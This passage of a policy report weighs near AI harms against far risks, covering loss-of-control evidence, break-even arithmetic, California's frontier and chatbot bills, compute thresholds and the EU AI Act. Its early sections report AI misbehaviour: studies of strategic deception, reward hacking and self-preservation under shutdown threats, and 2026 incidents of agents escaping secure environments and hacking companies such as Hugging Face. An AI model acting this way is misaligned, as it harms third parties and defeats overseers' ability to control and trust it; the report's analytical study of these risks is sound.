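# Near harms and far risks in AI decisions: cases from laboratories and governments

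## What it means to trade near harms against far risks

Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face two kinds of danger. Some damage is already happening, as people lose money to scams that AI systems wrote and criminals use the same systems to break into computers. Other damage is only possible so far, but it would be far larger, and some experts think it could include human extinction. Measures against the second kind often deprive people of benefits today. A company may keep a useful model off the market for months, or a legislature may require tests that slow every developer down. Decision-makers also make the opposite trade, accepting a present benefit that may increase the later danger.

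A near harm is damage that is already happening or expected within about a year, and that has identifiable victims or a measurable rate. One example is a hiring program that marks down women's applications. A far risk is a possible large-scale catastrophe that is later, less certain or without precedent, such as an epidemic from a pathogen designed with an AI system's help. Most far risks under discussion concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

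### Three meanings of "far"

A danger can be far because it is distant in time, like much of the sea-level rise that scientists are confident will follow from today's emissions. It can also be far because it is improbable, like a large asteroid strike next year, the chance of which astronomers can estimate to be small. Or it can be far because the evidence is too thin for anyone to say with confidence whether the chance is large or small.

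Arguments about AI often switch between these meanings. A lack of proof for a risk does not show that the risk is unlikely, and an unlikely risk may still be only two years away.

### How much of the far risk anyone has observed

Loss of control is hard to weigh against nearer harms mainly because the evidence on it is thin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. Some experts find this implausible, and others think it could end in extinction. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust, while the evidence on risks from future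 capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Late in 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The studies looked for eight properties that theorists consider necessary for an AI system to escape control. Three team members scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. One failing score made a study "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautionary scores made it "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on which way its results pointed, and mostly good scores made it "highly" plausible or implausible. Only one study, which found evidence against situational awareness, reached the highest level. The team then combined the studies of each property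 into a single judgement. A property was rated "speculative" if its studies conflicted evenly, as the two on autonomous replication did.

| Property | Meaning | Studies | Judgement of Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans, uses tools and acts without step-by-step direction | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Makes and maintains copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
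| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues an unintended goal that happened to work in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in the scoring of its work | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows and uses facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
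| Strategic deception | Induces false beliefs to reach some end | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The experiments behind these labels produced real but limited observations. In one, models trained on tasks with exploitable scoring went on to rewrite their own reward function in fewer than one per cent of trials, though nobody had trained them to do so. Further training did not remove the behaviour. In another, 16 leading models showed self-preserving behaviour under a staged threat of shutdown, but the scenario left a harmful act as the only way to preserve the model's goal. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in ordinary use.

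"Weakly plausible" therefore describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading it as "unlikely". Their verdict could be too high, because they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. A stricter scorer would leave only strategic deception at "weakly plausible". The verdict could also be too low, because the studies cover models only up to mid-2025. The negative verdict on situational awareness looks the most dated, since Bengio and colleagues had already reported in February 2026 that models regularly recognise test prompts as tests.

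In 2026, evidence also came from outside the staged experiments. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 "loss-of-control incidents", including the Hugging Face breach, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). In the lawsuit, "loss of control" has a looser meaning than in the definition above. A break-in with a known victim is a near harm. It is also evidence about the far risk because it shows agents crossing boundaries that their developers meant to hold, but it does not show that people would be unable to regain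 control.

The incidents also don't settle how dangerous the models of 2026 were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. People have observed several ingredients of a loss of control, both inside and outside the laboratory, but the step from those to an irreversible catastrophe is still an inference.

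### Comparing a cost today with a smaller chance of catastrophe

Suppose that a measure costs something now and makes a catastrophe less likely. The simplest test is to accept the cost if

C < Δp × L × d

where C is the cost today, Δp is the fall in the probability of the catastrophe, L is the size of the loss if it happens, and d is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later losses. C and L must be in the same unit, such as lives or money. C includes the cost of delay: the benefits that people lose, sometimes including their lives, because a system or its results arrive later.

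A hypothetical rule delays a medical AI system, and 100 people die this year as a result. The rule guards against a catastrophe that would kill one billion people. Without discounting, d is 1, and the rule breaks even when Δp is 100 divided by one billion, or one in ten million. This is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would justify the 100 deaths. If the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent before the rule, it need only drop to 0.99999 per cent.

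The right decision depends on whether the rule lowers the probability by more or less than that figure. If the rule lowers it by one in a million, it saves 1,000 lives on average, ten times as many as it loses. If the rule lowers it by one in a hundred million, it saves ten lives on average and loses 100, so the legislature should reject it, but no experiment could tell the two cases apart.

Discounting future losses means a rule must lower the probability of catastrophe by more to break even. At a yearly rate r, a loss t years away is multiplied by d = 1/(1 + r)^t. With a rate of 3 per cent and a catastrophe 30 years off, d is about 0.41, and the rule must lower the probability by about one in four million. With 5 per cent over a century, the requirement is about one in 76,000. Many philosophers reject discounting lives just because they come later, which puts d back at 1. The chance that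 the catastrophe never comes is a separate reason to discount, but it belongs in Δp, and including it in d as well would count it twice. The choice of rate hardly matters for a catastrophe only five years away, since 3 per cent moves the break-even point from one in ten million to about one in 8.6 million.

The three meanings of "far" affect the comparison in different ways. Lateness acts through d. Improbability limits Δp, because a measure cannot remove more risk than there is. Thin evidence widens the range of values for Δp that a reasonable person might hold. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the rule does nothing and a one in ten chance that it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. The average reduction is one in ten million, exactly the break-even point. If the regulator also sees a one in ten chance that the rule raises the probability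 by the same amount, perhaps by driving the work to a less careful developer, the average reduction falls to zero and there is no longer a case for the rule.

This sensitivity is the main objection to relying on the inequality alone. When L is a billion lives or more, almost any near harm looks acceptable if someone can argue for a tiny Δp, and nobody can check the argument. The objection is a good one, and it supports asking by what steps a measure would lower the risk and whether the measure could raise it. It does not justify ignoring far risks, because anyone who decides to do nothing also assumes a value for Δp. Even a measure that satisfies the inequality may be the wrong choice, since another might achieve the same reduction with the loss of only ten lives.

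Decision-makers seldom have numbers to put into the inequality. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment (AI systems having aims that conflict with their developers' intentions) on a chain of claims expressed in words. It calls some kinds of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and says catastrophic harm from one kind is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers could accept all of these phrases and still give answers to the break-even question that differ by a factor of a hundred.

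Disagreement over Δp also seems to explain more of the public quarrel than disagreement over values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a long-running technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, better evidence could in principle change how much near harm people are willing to accept to reduce a far risk.

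### The evidence dilemma

That evidence may come too late to use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may write an ineffective or harmful measure into law, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. In its *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warned that governments may get the evidence they need to act well only after the chance to act has passed. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the panel also found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey instructions.

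Part of the problem is that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Another part is that developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. For METR's review of the research-automation section two weeks later, the company also supplied extensive non-public data. Both reviews depended on what the developer agreed to share.

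Waiting for more evidence may not help with the worst outcomes. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions, which limits how much evidence they can gather. After deployment, the most severe failures might be impossible to detect or reverse. Acting only after harm has occurred suits voice-cloning fraud, where lessons from each case can help protect other people, but not an event that can happen only once.

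Some measures produce evidence, which makes the choice between acting and waiting less stark. Uuk and colleagues recommend two of them, incident reporting and independent risk assessment. Both cost comparatively little, a government can repeal them, and the evidence from them narrows the range for Δp. The hard cases are measures with high immediate costs and steps that nobody can reverse.

### Real conflicts and shared measures

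In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argued that there is little trade to make because near harms and far risks mostly call for the same rules. Their clearest example is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. This catches toxic output now and also shows how easily someone could manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Liability for damage makes developers test more carefully, whatever the kind of damage. Rules on how AI companies govern themselves help to enforce today's laws and can also restrain a race to release unsafe models. The professors also made a political argument. Laws against present harms give legislators something to amend later, and worry about catastrophe wins support for regulation from people who would not have backed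 it over discrimination or privacy.

The argument holds for measures of that kind. Testing for persuasion is another such measure, since it is relevant to both loss of control and deliberate misuse by people. But Tokson and colleagues go further and see little reason to think that work on one category of risk will impede work on another. This is harder to accept, because one benefit of regulation they list is that it might deter open-source AI development, which is difficult to regulate. Deterring it would hurt people who use open models today.

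Reducing near harms conflicts with reducing far risks when a single resource or decision cannot do both. A developer cannot release a model this month and also spend the month testing it. A government that keeps AI agents out of power grids and financial systems loses any benefits they would have brought, while one that lets them in takes on more risk if the safeguards prove inadequate. Staff and attention are also limited. Uuk and colleagues, who want more work on loss of control, concede that overestimating that risk could draw regulators away from more immediate and measurable harms. This is a milder form of the common complaint that talk of far risks is a distraction.

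### Four questions for eight decisions

The same four questions apply to each of the eight decisions that follow:

1. What did the decision-makers give up now?
2. Which far risk did they mean to lower?
3. What reasons did they record?
4. What followed?

Where they chose the present benefit instead, the first two questions become what they gained at the time and which far risk they left in place or increased.

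Four of the decisions belong wholly or mainly to governments: California's laws on the largest models, the European Union's separate rules for present harms and systemic risks, the British AI institute's choice of which harms to study, and the disputes over open weights (trained models that anyone can download and nobody can recall), where companies also decide. The other four centre on AI companies. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, developers built biology safeguards that also block legitimate research, OpenAI had to choose which dangers its safety framework would track, and the industry argued in 2026 over slowing down.

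This report includes these decisions because the people who made them documented their reasons, so the sample is unrepresentative. A company that releases a model on schedule without asking whether it should usually leaves no such document, and neither does a ministry that never takes up the question. The sample therefore over-represents organisations that weighed near harms against far risks, or that had a legal or public reason to appear to. The recorded reasons may also differ from the real ones, particularly where a company's safety argument and its commercial interest favoured the same decision.

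## California's compute thresholds: a veto in 2024 and two laws in 2025

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most dangerous AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone builds them. The usual method is a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with such a threshold, partly because he thought compute was the wrong thing to measure. In 2025 he signed a milder law with the same threshold.

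### How the arithmetic works

A language model learns from text that its developer has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A common estimate of the compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

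For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26. The example therefore uses 3.6 times the European threshold but only about a third of California's. The developer could train a model of the same size on nearly 42 trillion tokens before California's rules applied.

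California took its compute threshold from a federal order. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025), but by then the higher threshold had already appeared in state bills.

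A threshold of 10^26 operations excludes many of the systems that hurt people today. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about one 140th of California's threshold. A company can build a convincing companion chatbot on such a model. A program that scores job applications might have 100 million parameters and be trained on 10 billion tokens, which takes less than a ten-millionth of the threshold. Image generators that people use for deepfake pornography can also be far below it. Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy. To cover the hiring program, a legislature would have to regulate training runs that a student could finish over a weekend on one good graphics card, and the law would still not address how anyone used the result.

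### SB 1047 and the veto

Newsom decided on four bills that show how California treated near harms and far risks.

| Bill | Danger | Who or what it covers | Strictest duty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Veto, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Catastrophe | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Signed, September 2025 |
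| SB 243 | Harm from companion chatbots | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever the model's size | Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Signed, October 2025 |
| AB 1064 | Harm to children from companion chatbots | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever the model's size | Keep minors off any chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Veto, October 2025 |

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks or autonomous crimes that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, take reasonable care to prevent such harms, be able to switch off models under their control, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state attorney general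 would have received developers' safety plans and could have held developers liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Wiener softened the bill in August after advice from industry, removing a proposed regulatory division and the penalty of perjury. It then passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and OpenAI opposed it.

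Newsom (2024) began his veto message of 29 September by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which indicates the present benefit he wanted to protect. His objections concerned model size, deployment and evidence.

He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous or more so. In the same sentence he warned that the bill might curtail useful innovation, so he was objecting both that it covered too little and that it demanded too much. Both objections can be right if the bill's criterion selects the wrong models, but he did not propose another, and a law that covered every small model with dangerous potential would burden many more developers.

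Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. Judging a system by its use works well for near harms, since the damage from a biased hiring tool depends on which decisions an employer leaves to it. That test works badly for the far risks in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a chatbot that its developer released for homework and recipes. A model can also do damage before any customer has used it, as the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents showed.

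Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he insisted that any framework rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He never said what evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe would be enough. He also didn't estimate the bill's cost or how much it would reduce the risk, so it is unclear from his message whether he thought the reduction was too small to justify the cost or merely unproven.

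The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That description understates its audit and liability provisions. Legal Dive quotes Wiener as saying that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The veto preserved the present benefit but did not reduce the far risk, at least until the next legislative session.

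### SB 53: the same threshold with lighter duties

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn that advice into law, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in numbers. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing at least one of these things:

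- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only harm from a single incident, so it excludes harm that accumulates over many. If a companion chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users over a year, the total would exceed 50, but each death would be a separate incident, and encouraging suicide is not on the list. A biased hiring model could turn away a million applicants and still fall well outside the definition.

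The law also has a test of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Information from a model does not count if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one, and the baseline does not rise each time a company releases a more dangerous model.

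Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they look for and how they respond. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A new laboratory with billions in investment and no sales could train a model above the compute threshold without having to publish a framework or face fines.

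Legislators made the bill easier on industry before passing it. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Late amendments, listed by the California Legislature, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation and kept the assessments of internal use confidential. The new maximum is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to it. The bill became stricter in one respect, as legislators lowered the casualty figure from 100.

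SB 53 allows a developer to release a model after a bad assessment, provided the company follows its own framework and publishes what the law requires. The immediate burden is therefore mostly paperwork, with little delay. Suppose that all the companies together spend $100 million a year on compliance. If the worst outcome were a $1 billion incident, the law would have to lower the yearly chance of one by ten percentage points to break even, which is hardly credible. For a $1 trillion disaster, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. The law therefore makes sense mainly as protection against events far worse than the smallest ones it covers.

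It is doubtful whether reporting duties lower the chance of such events without a way to check the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to the same group.

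SB 53's incident rules also have a gap. When an AI agent breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the developer must report it only if someone died or was injured, a catastrophic risk came true, or the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody, causes less than $1 billion in damage and involves no such deception seems to be exempt. The state may therefore never learn of some of the near misses that make incident reporting useful.

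### SB 243 and AB 1064: companion chatbots

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates chatbots according to their function, regardless of training compute. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and some video-game characters.

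An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may run the chatbot only if it maintains a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. When it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, whereas only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53.

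The legislature had also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in erotic exchanges, or flattering a child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* describes the two bills as duelling proposals, with children's safety advocates backing AB 1064. By then families had begun suing chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. Supporters cited research finding that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and that about a third of users reported negative experiences.

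Industry groups replied that no general-purpose model could meet the standard (their arguments appear with the veto message in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto*, 2025). Advice on healthy eating might help most teenagers but reinforce another's eating disorder, and the model would have no information about the disorder unless the teenager mentioned it. This objection to the wording is serious because a bad answer is almost always foreseeable when a system gives varied answers to millions of people. A rule about what the chatbot could do is therefore much stricter than a rule about what the operator must do to prevent bad answers.

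Newsom accepted the objection and vetoed AB 1064, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He added that adolescents had to learn to use AI safely because it would be everywhere in their future. He weighed a later benefit against a near harm, the reverse of what his 2024 veto message on SB 1047 would lead one to expect. In that message he had asked legislators to address actual deployment, identifiable victims and known risks, and AB 1064 did so.

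How strictly each bill restricted companies explains Newsom's four decisions better than how distant the danger was. Both vetoed bills could have kept a product from some or all of its users. The two laws he signed require companies to disclose, report and maintain procedures, but let them go on selling. Lobbying could also explain this pattern. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, blames a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign for the veto. Newsom's messages cannot show how much of his reasoning came before he made his decisions. AB 1064's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, planned to reintroduce it in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025).

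### Is training compute a good trigger?

SB 53 kept the compute threshold, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most, but narrowed it to models that developers train on broad data and design for general use. It therefore excludes a specialised biology model even above 10^26 operations, although Newsom had used specialised models as his example of what a size limit would miss. Biden's lower threshold for biological data had covered some specialised models.

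Counting operations still has good arguments for it. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply, and an outsider can check the developer's figure against records of chips and electricity. Capability tests need a finished model, and their results depend on how thorough the testers are, which gives a developer that wants to avoid regulation a reason to test less thoroughly. Training at this scale also costs so much that a high threshold exempts almost all small companies and university groups. SB 53 uses the threshold only to decide which developers must look for danger, and leaves assessing that danger to the tests in each company's framework.

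Better algorithms weaken the case for a fixed compute threshold over time. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027 and about 3 × 10^24 in 2030, which is below the European threshold. If the ability is dangerous in itself, like competent help with a pathogen, California's law would cover the first model to have it but miss later models that needed less compute. The law could still provide an early warning if dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute and somebody uses the interval to prepare.

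Developers now get much of a model's skill after the main training run, through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. SB 53 accounts for this by adding the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original total. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a small firm could remove the safeguards from another company's very capable open model and stay outside the law.

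The count also excludes the compute a model uses when it answers. Models often do better on hard problems when they can reason at length or when many copies work together. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning from the 400-billion-parameter model would take 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of California's threshold. An operator could make a model much more capable this way without changing its legal status. The definition doesn't mention distillation either, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers to gain some of its ability at a fraction of the cost.

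These objections are reasons not to assume that a model below the compute threshold is safe, and not to leave the threshold unchanged for long. The California legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, noting that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider how far in advance developers can tell that they are covered and how easily outsiders can verify it.

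### New York and Illinois

Other states have kept California's approach and tightened parts of it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to the payments news outlet The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The proposed version of the bill, which was later changed, would have counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, the Future of Privacy Forum noted, which is hard to show for an event that has never happened.

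Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). SB 1047 would have required such audits in California from 2026, and the early version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. A company that operates in both states will face the audits anyway, so the Illinois law may supply some of the checking that California gave up.

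### The federal drive against state laws

By the time these laws passed, the federal government was trying to get rid of many state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 different ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states responsible. He also asked advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws.

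The order barred the advisers from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety. It has no such exemption for laws on catastrophic risk, although it lets officials add other topics. Two of its instructions seem aimed at SB 53 and RAISE, which work almost entirely through disclosure. The Commerce Department had to identify laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

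The order protected child-safety laws only from the proposed statute, not from the task force's lawsuits or the Commerce Department's list, so SB 243, which also compels companies to disclose information, had no guaranteed immunity. The order also did not favour laws against near harms in general. The one state law Trump singled out for criticism was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which addresses harms such as biased hiring.

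In 2026 members of Congress began to propose federal rules on catastrophic risk, rather than only proposing to remove state rules. A bipartisan House draft in June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have blocked state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Read literally, that phrase covers SB 53 far more clearly than SB 243, which governs how companies operate chatbots. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

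In July, two House Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support, adding independent audits to uniform rules on incidents and catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further than any state law. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

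Whether preemption raises or lowers the far risk depends on what replaces the state laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must be a single preemptive statute because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Some of that burden is real, since a developer with three incident deadlines and three audit regimes has less time for testing. But if Congress overrides the state laws with a weaker standard, or blocks new ones for three years before federal duties take effect, the public loses the few checks it has, while developers benefit immediately.

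Congress has not yet replaced the state laws. In mid-September it still had no consensus and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. SB 53 already allows for a federal standard. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

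## The European Union's rules for present harms and for systemic risks

The European Union regulates both present harms and systemic risks in one law, the AI Act of 2024, whereas California dealt with catastrophic risks and companion chatbots in separate bills. The Act sets different duties, supervisors and start dates for the two kinds of danger. Two later decisions shifted the emphasis toward systemic risks. In 2025 the experts drafting a code of practice for the largest models required developers to study weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but gave less weight to discrimination. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing by 16 months but kept the rules for the largest models on schedule.

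### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

Part of the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and it mainly addresses near harms. The uses it classes as "high-risk" include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as safety functions in products such as medical devices. A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies with the law. Public authorities and some private users must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before using it. National authorities do most of the supervision.

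Another part regulates general-purpose models, whatever their use. All developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones. The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model that poses such risk must also test it, including by red teaming, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models.

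The Act's definition of "systemic risk" covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the term can include harms that are already happening as well as far risks. The dispute over the code of practice was largely about how to read this definition.

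### What European specialists worried about in 2024

Shortly after negotiators agreed on the Act, the Brussels think tank CEPS published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), which attacks the influence of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be policymakers' absolute priority. The paper objects that longtermists refuse to discount later losses, and so let one hypothetical catastrophe outweigh everything else. It argues that they also overlook other threats, such as pandemics and climate change, that AI could help to reduce. It adds that survival is not the only goal, since people now and in the future also need education, work and healthy ecosystems. CEPS praised the Act for regulating AI systems that already affect people's lives.

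The point about other threats is strong, because a rule that slows AI down could raise one risk of catastrophe while lowering another. The point about discounting is weaker. CEPS places superintelligence in the very far future, but many people who fear it expect it within years, too soon for discounting to matter much. Even someone who gives no weight to future generations could want to protect the people alive today.

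A small survey from the same year shows how some European specialists ranked the dangers. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that brings out disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards consensus. They invited 203 people in the first round and heard from 29 over two rounds, 12 of whom answered both times. The 22 who took part in the first round could each pick up to three risks as the most prominent for democratic societies:

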